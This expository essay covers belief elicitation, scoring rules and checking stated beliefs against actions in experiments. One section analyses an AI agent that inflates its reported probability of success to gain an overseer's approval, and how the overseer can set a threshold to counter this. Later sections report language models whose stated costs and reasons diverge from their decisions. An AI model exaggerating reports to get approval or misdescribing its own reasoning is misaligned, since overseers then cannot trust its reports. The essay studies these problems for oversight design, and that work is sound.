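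The quadratic rule causes this because it pays as much for being sure of a wrong answer as for being sure of a right one. Cutting the maximum bonus to $1 would remove the temptation. The researcher could also use a version of de Finetti's random-price method that economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The student reports a confidence of r, and the researcher draws a number z between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If z is at most r, the student wins a prize if the answer is correct. If z is higher, the student wins the prize with probability z. An honest student with confidence q then wins with probability

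$$\int_0^q q\,dz+\int_q^1 z\,dz=\frac{1+q^2}{2},$$

which is 0.58 for answer A and 0.50 for answer D. Because this probability rises with q, the student does best to give the likeliest answer.

The same mechanism would distort the farmer's decision to harvest. Suppose the insurer asks him how likely his choice is to look right in hindsight, and the prize is 100. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.41, he should harvest, but harvesting has only a 0.41 chance of looking right, while waiting has a 0.59 chance. Waiting loses him 1 on the crop but raises his expected prize from 58 to 67, so he waits. The quadratic rule would not distort this choice, because its expected payment is the same at 0.41 as at 0.59.

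The insurer can avoid the problem by asking the farmer for the chance of rain and paying by the same rule whatever the farmer did. This is practical because there are only two states, rain or no rain. With many states, it takes many numbers to describe a full belief, and researchers usually want just one number.

### Which questions leave the choice alone?

Pęski and Stewart work out which single-number questions a researcher can pay an agent to answer without changing the agent's decision. Each question assigns a number X(a, θ) to every action a and state θ, and the agent reports the expected value of X given the action taken. For example, if X is 1 when the action turns out to be the best one and 0 otherwise, the agent reports the probability of being right. They call a question incentivizable if there is a payment scheme under which, for every possible belief, the honest answer earns strictly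 more than any other and the best actions are the same as they would be without the question.

A researcher with such a scheme can truthfully tell participants to make the decision as if there were no question. The alternative, surprising them with the question afterwards, is unlikely to work when an experiment repeats the task.

The analysis focuses on adjacent actions, whose belief regions share a border. Two actions are adjacent if, at some belief, both are best and no other action is. When the farmer can also cover his crop, waiting and covering are adjacent because they tie for best at a belief of 0.25. Waiting and harvesting are not adjacent, because covering is better than both at any belief where they tie.

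An agent on a border is indifferent between the two actions, so even a slight difference in what it expects to earn from the question decides the choice. The question must therefore be worth the same after either action, all along the border. Pęski and Stewart prove that, for adjacent actions a and b, this forces the two versions of the question to satisfy

$$X(b,\theta)=\sigma X(a,\theta)+\rho\,[u(b,\theta)-u(a,\theta)]+\kappa$$

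for some constants σ, ρ and κ, with σ not zero. The expression in brackets averages zero on the border, where the two actions have the same expected utility. An agent there who knows the honest answer after one action can therefore calculate the honest answer after the other. The condition excludes few questions with three states and none with two.

Asking for the agent's expected payoff works in every decision problem, and so does asking for expected regret, which is how much the agent expects to lose compared with someone who knew the state in advance. A farmer at the threshold of 0.4 has an expected regret of 24 whether he waits or harvests, so paying for this answer gives him no reason to favor either action. Regret is also the more useful question for the insurer, because a farmer who harvests expects a payoff of 60 whatever he believes, but his expected regret is 40(1 − p), which reveals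 p.

Whether other questions can be incentivized depends on which actions are adjacent. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, Pęski and Stewart find every incentivizable question for three kinds of problem.

| Adjacent actions | Example | Questions a researcher can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, or a tree without loops | Guessing a number, with a penalty for squared error | Any question that satisfies the condition above for each adjacent pair |
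| Every pair | A multiple-choice question | Expected payoff, after any rescaling for each action and any addition that depends only on the state |
| Pairs that differ in a single task | A test with several questions | The same, but the tasks may have different weights |

Asking people how likely they are to be right is safe in an ordinary multiple-choice problem only because their expected payoff is the reward multiplied by that probability. If a near miss earns half the reward and there are at least four possible answers, no payment scheme works for this question. When people guess a number that has at least five possible values, no payment scheme works for asking how likely their guess is to be within a given distance of the truth. Enke and Graeber asked a question like this, without paying for the answers, to measure how much people doubt their own decisions.

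On a test with several questions, a researcher can pay students to state their expected score without giving them a reason to change their answers, but can't do the same for the probability of reaching a cut-off. Suppose a test asks the same question four times, with the same four possible answers. A student who gives the most likely answer a probability of 0.4 should choose it every time, for an expected score of 1.6. But the probability of scoring at least 1 is then only 0.4. A student who chooses a different answer each time scores exactly 1, and can report being certain to score at least 1. A researcher can also pay students to predict how much better they did on the second half of a test than on the first. Students could gain on the prediction by failing the first half on purpose, but they would lose more on the test if it pays enough.

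Many experiments on overconfidence have paid for answers to questions that can give participants a reason to distort their performance. In Niederle and Vesterlund's original tournament experiment, participants added numbers and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. Pęski and Stewart point out that someone with little hope of winning could add badly on purpose and guess last place. Their theorems show that some beliefs would make a distortion worthwhile, but they don't show how many participants hold such beliefs or notice the opportunity.

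### Hedging one payment with the other

A question that doesn't change a risk-neutral agent's choice can still let a risk-averse agent insure against a bad outcome. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, give the example of two players who each choose A or B. Suppose each earns $10 if they choose the same letter, and another $10 for correctly guessing the other's choice. A player who chooses A and guesses B gets $10 for certain, while guessing A instead would give $20 or nothing. If the player's utility is the square root of the money, the certain $10 is better unless the player thinks the other is more than about 71 per cent likely to choose one of the letters.

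The remedy is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random at the end. A good guess then can't make up for a bad choice, because the player never receives both payments. Blanco and colleagues used this remedy to measure how much people hedge without it.

In their first experiment, a first mover could take a safe 10 or trust a second mover, who then decided whether the first mover got 14 or 7. Before choosing as first movers, participants guessed how many of nine others would repay trust. If participants paid for both the guess and the choice had been hedging, they should have trusted more often or made lower guesses when they trusted, but they did neither. The hedge was much easier to see in the second experiment, where two players earned 16 and 14 if they chose different letters and nothing if they chose the same one. Choosing X and stating with certainty that the other player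 would choose X guaranteed at least 15.

| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: trusted the second mover | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| First experiment: average guess of those who trusted, out of nine | 6.13 | 6.18 |
| Second experiment: choice and guess that fit a hedge | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 12 of 74 (16.2%) |
| Second experiment: described the hedge in a questionnaire | 15 of 40 | 2 of 74 |

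The difference in hedge-like choices is borderline (p = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on another). The questionnaires make hedging a more convincing explanation, since 11 of the 13 people whose choices fitted a hedge also described it. Some participants saw that they could hedge but expected others to do so, and chose Y to match up with them. Paying for guesses therefore changed how people played even when they did not hedge themselves. Paying for only one randomly chosen task didn't eliminate hedge-like choices, and a few participants explained that they wanted to be sure of being right in at least one task.

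The crop insurer can't use this remedy at all, because it can't toss a coin to decide whether the farmer keeps his harvest.

### When the agent already has something at stake

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler (1988) examined how an expert's other interests in an event affect three ways of eliciting its probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which pay out if the event happens. An expert whose utility is linear in money gives an honest answer under all three. For other experts, all three methods can give wrong answers if the expert stands to gain or lose from the event, apart from the elicitor's payment. Without such a stake, lotteries still work, and the other two methods become accurate as the payments shrink towards zero.

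The farmer's own decision can give him a stake in the weather. Suppose he has savings of 100 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth. If he believes the probability of rain is 0.3, he waits, and ends up with 200 if it stays dry and 100 if it rains. A little extra money is then worth twice as much to him if it rains, so a small quadratic payment leads him to report about 0.46 instead of 0.3. If he had harvested, he would have had 160 in any weather and reported 0.3.

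An insurer who asks every farmer in the valley the same question will therefore get inflated answers from those who waited and accurate ones from those who harvested. It may conclude that this farmer chose badly, because he reports 0.46 and a risk-neutral farmer would harvest above 0.4. Making the payment even smaller doesn't help. But an insurer who knows the farmer's savings and attitude to risk can use the fact that he hasn't harvested to work out the distortion and recover his actual belief, 0.3.

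### When the answer decides something

Experts may also care about what the elicitor does with their answer. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a company's strategy officer who asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. The officer will develop the product if the reported probability is high enough, and the division head gains influence if the company develops it.

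Suppose the officer develops the product at any report of 0.4 or more, pays by the quadratic rule, and the division head values development at 0.09 in the same units. A division head who believes the probability is 0.3 loses 0.01 by reporting 0.4 and gains 0.09. Anyone with a belief between 0.1 and 0.4 would also report 0.4.

Boutilier's solution is to subtract the expert's benefit from the payment. If d(r) is the decision that follows a report of r, and b(d, x) is what that decision is worth to the expert when the outcome is x, the officer pays

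$$C(r,x)=S(r,x)-b(d(r),x).$$

The division head's total gain is then S(r, x), so honesty is best if S is a proper scoring rule. Boutilier proves that every payment making honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. In the example, the officer deducts 0.09 whenever the report leads to development.

To do this, the officer must know what the decision is worth to the expert. If the officer deducts only 0.05, a benefit of 0.04 remains, and division heads with beliefs between 0.2 and 0.4 still report 0.4. Boutilier derives general limits on such misreporting. These limits are tighter when the officer knows more about the expert's interests, and when the scoring rule's convex curve bends more sharply near the beliefs where the decision changes.

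### A threshold that allows for exaggeration

An elicitor who can't adjust the payment may still be able to change the decision rule. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study this situation for an AI agent that asks permission to act without human review. The agent reports the probability that its action will succeed. A strictly proper rule scores the report, and the overseer uses the same report to decide whether to approve the action. Training has given the agent a reason to want both a good score and approval.

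Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions whose probability of success is at least 0.4, the score is quadratic, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, the agent gets approval whenever its belief is above 0.1, just as the division head did. The overseer should instead set the bar at the report r₀ for which an agent with a belief of exactly 0.4 would lose as much by exaggerating as it gains from approval:

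$$(r_0-0.4)^2=0.09,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_0=0.4+\sqrt{0.09}=0.7.$$

| The agent's belief | Its best report | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Its belief | Refuses |
| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.7 | Approves |
| Above 0.7 | Its belief | Approves |

The overseer makes the same decisions it would make if it could see the agent's beliefs, even though many of the reports are too high. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't too valuable to the agent. The bar doesn't depend on how common each belief is. The overseer also doesn't need to jump suddenly from refusal to approval. In the example, the probability of approval could rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to one at 0.7, but any shallower line would cause mistakes.

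They also show that the overseer can't have both ideal decisions and honest reports. Suppose the overseer approved each action with a probability equal to the report. Every interior report would be too high by 0.045, so anyone could recover the agent's belief by subtracting that amount, but the overseer would approve about a third of the actions that the agent gave a 0.3 chance of success. To separate good actions from bad ones perfectly, the overseer needs a rule under which agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all send the same report, so no correction can recover their beliefs. The overseer loses nothing, but it matters to anyone else who uses the report, such as a doctor reading a triage score.

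The overseer has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If the overseer thought approval was worth 0.04 when it was actually worth 0.09, it would set the bar at 0.6 and approve agents with beliefs as low as 0.3. If approval is worth more than 0.36, an agent with a belief of 0.4 gains more from approval than it loses by reporting certainty, so no bar is high enough to keep it out. In that case, the overseer can make approval less attractive by granting it only some of the time. For example, if approval is worth 0.72, approving half of the agents that report certainty, and no others, keeps out those with beliefs below 0.4. But it also turns away half of those with higher beliefs.

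### Asking without paying

If the insurer pays nothing for an answer, the farmer's words can carry information only if he cares about what the insurer does next. A farmer who wants advice on when to harvest has reason to describe his barometer honestly. A farmer who only wants a lower premium will say whatever lowers it, and an insurer who knows this will ignore him. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify.

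*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies the less promising case, in which the agent prefers the same action from the elicitor whatever the truth is. Suppose a farmer knows whether his field is exposed or sheltered, and the insurer wants to give a discount of 0 for an exposed field and 1 for a sheltered one. Every farmer wants the largest discount. If the insurer fully commits to a rule, some farmers will give each answer only if both answers earn the same discount on average. But then farmers have no reason to base their answers on the truth, so the insurer can't count on learning anything.

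Iakovlev finds that the insurer can do better by committing itself only partly. Suppose it promises a discount of 0 to farmers who say "exposed" and 1 to those who say "sheltered", but the promise binds only half the time. Otherwise, the insurer gives whatever discount it thinks right after hearing the answer, which we can write as a(exposed) or a(sheltered). Farmers will use both answers only if

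$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,a(\text{exposed})=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\,a(\text{sheltered}).$$

The two discretionary discounts must therefore differ by 1, which is possible only if a(exposed) is 1 and a(sheltered) is 0. The insurer would choose those discounts only if it were certain that farmers who say "exposed" have sheltered fields and those who say "sheltered" have exposed ones. So the insurer can infer each field's type exactly by reversing the farmer's answer.

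In this simple version, the insurer gives exactly the wrong discount whenever its promise binds. If the promise binds nine times in ten, the promised discounts need to differ by only one ninth to have the same effect. Iakovlev shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best arrangement uses a fixed rule for most decisions and discretion for only a few. A yes-or-no question is enough, however much the agent knows. One application is to algorithms that set bail, with a human judge deciding some cases.

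This gives the insurer much weaker assurance than a scoring rule does. Every farmer expects a discount of one half whichever answer he gives, so he loses nothing by departing from the pattern. The argument also assumes that the farmers won't all give the same answer, although no arrangement of this kind can prevent them from doing so. Iakovlev defends this assumption with experimental evidence that people tend to avoid such uniform behaviour.

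An elicitor who can't pay may still have information that the agent wants. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a sender who decides what to reveal about an unknown state to a receiver who has private information and chooses between two actions. The sender could first ask for a report and tailor what it reveals to the answer, or it could give every receiver the same information. In this setting, where payoffs are linear, the sender can achieve the same results either way.

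The example of a weather service that wants farmers to harvest early shows why asking doesn't help. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, and some farmers harvest once they believe it is at least 0.4, while others wait until they believe it is at least 0.6. If the service knew a farmer's threshold, it could issue warnings that raise his belief exactly to that threshold. It would warn a farmer with a threshold of 0.4 on 75 per cent of days, and rain would follow 40 per cent of the warnings. It would warn a farmer with a threshold of 0.6 on half of days, and rain would follow 60 per cent of the warnings.

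If the service has to ask farmers for their thresholds, those with the lower threshold will claim to have the higher one. The warnings meant for them only make them indifferent between harvesting and waiting, so these warnings gain them nothing. On half of all days, the warnings meant for higher-threshold farmers would let lower-threshold farmers harvest when the chance of rain is 0.6, which is worth 20 more to them than waiting. To get honest answers, the service would have to give lower-threshold farmers warnings that are at least as useful to them, and it could then achieve the same result with a single public forecast.

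The equivalence concerns what the sender can get people to do, so a service that simply wanted to know the farmers' thresholds might still have reason to ask. It also depends on the receiver having only two actions. In a supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that when there are more than two, for example if farmers can also cover their crops, a sender who asks for reports can generally achieve outcomes that no single public forecast could.

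## How well do reports match actions in experiments?

An insurer who asks the farmer for his probability of rain and also watches the field can check the answer against the action. A farmer who says 0.3 should leave the crop standing if his threshold is 0.4. Economists have made many such comparisons in laboratory games, where the unknown state is another player's action. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so can calculate a player's best reply to any stated belief, which is the action that earns the most on average if that belief is right.

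### Best replies to stated beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 undergraduates play 60 rounds of the game below, each against the same opponent throughout. Each cell gives the first player's points and then the second player's. A point was worth 5 cents.

| | Second player chooses Green | Second player chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
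| First player chooses Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| First player chooses Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

If the first player gives probability g to the opponent choosing Green, Green earns 3 + 3g on average and Red earns 5 − 2g. Green is therefore better when g is above 0.4, the same threshold as the farmer's. For the second player, Red is better when they give a probability above 0.4 to the opponent choosing Green.

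Before each choice, the players wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to choose each colour, and they earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. Nyarko and Schotter kept this payment small because the two players might have settled into a predictable pattern if they could earn more by predicting than by playing. About 75 per cent of choices were best replies to the stated beliefs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

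An observer who saw only the choices would have had to guess the players' beliefs. One common guess is that players expect an opponent to choose each colour as often as in the past. Only about 55 per cent of choices were best replies to beliefs calculated this way, so the stated beliefs predicted players' own choices better. The calculated beliefs differed from the stated ones by about 25 percentage points on average, but were slightly better forecasts of what opponents did. Players earned an average of $4.26 for their reports and would have earned $4.43 by reporting past frequencies.

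Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker found much less agreement in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their participants played 14 different games, each with three actions per player, without learning the outcome of any game. Payment for the stated beliefs again followed a quadratic rule. Pedro Rey-Biel used the same kind of payment in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009), with ten simpler games that also had three actions per player.

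| Experiment | Best replies to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter, two actions | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, three actions, choices first | 52% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, three actions, beliefs first | 59% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel, three actions | 67% | 33% |

Rey-Biel's 67 per cent is about as good as the 75 per cent in the two-action game, since each is roughly halfway between random choice and perfect agreement. The 52 per cent is little more than a quarter of the way. Agreement was much higher in another two-action game, where Charles Manski and Claudia Neri found in 2013 that 89 per cent of choices were best replies.

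### Why reports and actions disagree

Some of the mismatch may come from inaccurate reports. In the Green and Red game, a first player whose real belief in Green is 0.35 should choose Red. If this player reports 0.42, choosing Red looks like a mistake. Danz and colleagues found that many people shift their reports towards one half even when the correct probability is on the screen, and small errors of this kind are enough to move a report across the threshold where the best choice changes.

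The choices may also be careless, especially when little is at stake. A first player who believes that Green has probability 0.5 loses only half a point, or 2.5 cents, by choosing the wrong colour. Nyarko and Schotter fitted a curve relating choices to the difference in expected points. It implies that players chose the better colour about 57 per cent of the time when it was worth half a point more, and about 85 per cent when it was worth three points more, the largest difference possible. So even players who reported being certain of their opponent's choice seem to have picked the wrong colour about one time in seven, an error that cost them 15 cents and can't be explained by indifference near the threshold.

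The experimenter may also have the wrong payoffs, because players may care about something besides their own average earnings. Risk aversion would matter little in the Green and Red game. If a player's utility were the square root of the points, the threshold would move from 0.4 to about 0.41 for the first player and 0.38 for the second. A wish to increase the total payoff would have no effect, because the two players' points always add up to eight. But a player who meets the same opponent 60 times may give up points now to influence what the opponent expects later. In games where the total varies, players may also be generous or spiteful. Rey-Biel discusses how risk aversion, efficiency and social preferences could affect his results.

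Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker favour the explanation that their participants thought about the games differently in the two tasks, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn a belief. Participants paid attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs, but many chose actions as if the opponent would pick at random. Using a statistical model that allowed for noise in both tasks, the researchers still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind the reports and the actions.

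An elicitor could deal with random errors in reports by asking several times and averaging the answers, and with wrong payoffs by estimating better ones. Neither fix would help if people form one belief about the opponent to act and another to answer. Even an honest report might then differ from the belief behind the action.

### When asking changes play

Comparing reports with actions also assumes that people would have acted the same way if nobody had asked for their beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter checked this with 26 players who never stated beliefs. These players chose the best reply to the frequencies of their opponents' past moves 59 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for players who had to state beliefs, so asking made little difference.

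In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) got a different result with a more lopsided game. They chose it because simulations suggested it would make changes in play easier to detect. The 19-point prize was worth $3.80, at 20 cents a point.

| | Second player chooses Left | Second player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Up | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First player chooses Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

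Pairs of players played a game for 36 rounds. Some answered no questions, some guessed their opponent's next move without payment, and some stated a probability for that move and could earn up to 10 cents under the quadratic rule. Paying for probabilities changed how first players chose over the course of the game. It had no such effect on second players, and unpaid guessing had no significant effect on either.

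To find out what had changed, Rutström and Wilcox fitted a model in which players start with a belief about the opponent and revise it as they see what the opponent does. The table compares the starting beliefs that best explain the first players' choices with what second players did in the first round.

| | Second players who chose Left in round one | First players' starting belief in Left, inferred from their choices |
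|---|---|---|
| No question | 40% | 0.89 |
| Unpaid guess | 22% | 0.62 |
| Paid probability | 35% | 0.45 |

The estimate of 0.89 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29. But first players who had to state probabilities evidently began with a more realistic view of their opponents. By the last 12 rounds, experience had largely removed the difference between the groups.

Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the chance of winning 19 points draws first players towards Up before they have thought much about the opponent, and that a scoring rule makes them think. Second players have no such temptation. The same explanation could fit the Green and Red game, where the payoffs are fairly even and asking for beliefs had little effect, but it remains a conjecture based on a few games. Pęski and Stewart likewise suspect that the question changed how people thought more than it distorted their incentives.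 A payment of at most 10 cents would hardly be worth using as a hedge when the prize was $3.80.

Rutström and Wilcox also inferred first players' beliefs from their opponents' past moves. Contrary to the earlier finding, these inferred beliefs predicted the first players' choices better than their paid reports did. The advantage was statistically clear only for a version of the model in which players also considered what had happened in the previous round. The comparison slightly favored the inferred beliefs, because they came from a model with three extra parameters that the researchers had fitted to the same choices.

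They treat both the stated and the inferred belief as estimates of a latent belief, the one that guides the action. If people are not fully aware of why they lean towards an action, a player who states a belief is partly guessing at the latent belief, as an observer would.

### Inferring a language model's belief from many answers

Researchers can't be sure that a language model values the points they promise it, so they can't calculate which action is best for it as they can for a player in a laboratory game. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) adds that a stated probability might track an internal state or might be wording only weakly linked to the model's choices.

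Researchers can put the same case to a model many times in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to test whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for a model's answers to many different questions.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model gave 16 kinds of output:

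- one numerical probability, and two multiple-choice answers about how likely the event was
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent"
- four bets at different odds
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error.

The last three groups match each other. A bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking on average when the probability of disease is above one third. Screening has the same threshold if missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

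Let z be the inferred belief for a case. Smolin and Wilder assume that the numerical reports scatter around z and that, for each yes-or-no question j,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}{\Pr(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

The model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises, and β sets how sharply its answers change around a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a belief of 0.3, the model says yes 63 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 83 per cent of the time if β is 3. Smolin and Wilder estimated these curves from one set of cases. They then took new cases, hid some of the answers, inferred z from the rest and predicted the hidden ones.

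They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker ones scored much lower because their answers rose less consistently with z. Using two numbers for z instead of one did not improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on question types and domains that were not used to fit the curves.

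Asking once for a probability worked nearly as well as this whole procedure. For the best models, the reported probability alone accounted for over 90 per cent of the improvement in prediction over guessing. It was a much poorer summary for weak models, which also tended to require a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models showed almost none of this inconsistency, and their thresholds were close to those in their instructions.

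Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. A capable model could therefore estimate a probability in its written reasoning and compare it with the threshold it was given, which would make its reports and decisions agree. That is a reasonable way to use a belief, but the agreement might be weaker in tasks that don't lead the model to think in probabilities.

The written reasoning also affected what the model believed afterward. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same line of reasoning than when they followed different ones. An elicitor who questions a model in one conversation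 and watches it act in another may therefore be comparing two somewhat different beliefs.

### The costs a model states and the costs it acts on

In the betting and threshold experiments, the instructions specified the models' objective. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead left the objective unspecified and inferred it. They reused the models and medical cases from the earlier diagnosis study, where a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer.

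If missing a disease is four times as bad for a model as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm, the model's best decision depends on the probability p that the disease is present. With the loss from a false alarm set to 1, the expected loss is 4p for ruling out the disease, 1 − p for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring. The model should therefore rule out the disease when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5 and defer in between. An observer who knows the probabilities can infer the two loss ratios from these thresholds. Yamin and colleagues did this with a statistical model that allows for some randomness in the decisions. They also asked each model to state the losses it would use, and counted how often its decisions were best given the stated or inferred losses.

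| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated for the task in general | Decisions that fit the costs it stated for the specific case | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which made it easy to find costs that fit their decisions. Even so, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the model's own description of its priorities predicted its decisions less well than picking one of the three actions at random would have.

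The inferred costs depend on the reported probabilities being right. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random errors of about 10 per cent to the reports changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. A consistent bias could change the ratios more. If the model in the example always reported half of what it believed, its thresholds would seem to be 0.0625 and 0.25, and an observer would conclude that it considered a missed disease 12 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of four times.

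As in the game with the $3.80 prize, drawing attention to the probability changed behaviour. When the prompt included the probability that the model had reported in another conversation, the models deferred less, and between 85 and 100 per cent of their decisions fitted the costs inferred from their new behaviour. Giving them the correct probability had a similar effect. This is evidence against treating beliefs and preferences as separate parts of a model. If they were separate, an observer could use the old costs to predict how much a better probability would improve the decisions. Yamin and colleagues found a weak negative correlation of −0.26 between the predicted and actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they allowed for the change in costs.

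### The reasons a model gives

Models also don't always report accurately which considerations decided their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four families of models, with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most.

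From 400 such problems in each theme, they estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and durability 0.4, a drug that is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on durability scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the model has a 67 per cent chance of choosing it. Efficacy is the inferred driver of this choice. On new problems, the estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the model named the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time.

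Many of the disagreements occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In such cases the model named an attribute other than the top one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when one attribute clearly contributed most. Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute from the description of both options. Removing the attribute inferred from the model's choices changed the decision in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The model's choices were therefore a better guide to what mattered than its stated reasons, although those were also informative. When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute less than 1 per cent of the time.

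Choices alone can't show whether the weights are beliefs or preferences, though Freedman and Toni call them "superficial beliefs". A model told to seek the best five-year outcome for patients might give safety a large weight because it believes unsafe drugs lead to worse outcomes, or because it favours safety for its own sake.

### What agreement can establish

Reports and actions can agree and still imply the wrong belief. The farmer for whom money is worth twice as much in the rain believes the chance of rain is 0.3, but he reports about 0.46 under the quadratic rule, and he harvests. An insurer who assumes that he values money equally in either weather expects him to harvest at any belief above 0.4, and so sees no inconsistency. The report and the action would agree at any other belief too, because the extra value of money in the rain doubles the odds he reports and halves the odds at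 which he starts to harvest. If he honestly reported 0.3 without being paid, the harvest would look like a mistake to the insurer.

Reports and actions can also agree because the action shapes the report. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge that their players might have picked a colour for some other reason and then stated a belief that justified it. Asking for the belief first doesn't rule this out, since a player may already have decided. But this explanation is less plausible when a report predicts decisions that the agent makes elsewhere, on different terms, so the evidence from Smolin and Wilder is stronger than a match between one report and one action.

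But a number that predicts many decisions need not be a probability. A model's answers about kidney disease might all depend on how ill the patient seems, which could rise and fall with the probability of disease without being a probability itself. The weaker models fit this description fairly well, because their answers moved together but their thresholds did not match their instructions. The strongest models usually responded to a decision rule stated in probabilities as an agent whose belief was z should, which is better evidence that z works as a probability.

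Whether that makes z a belief depends partly on what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder quote the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, successful prediction is the right kind of evidence. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. Someone who takes a belief to be a particular kind of internal state would also want to find that state inside the model, and no collection of answers and decisions can show that it is there.
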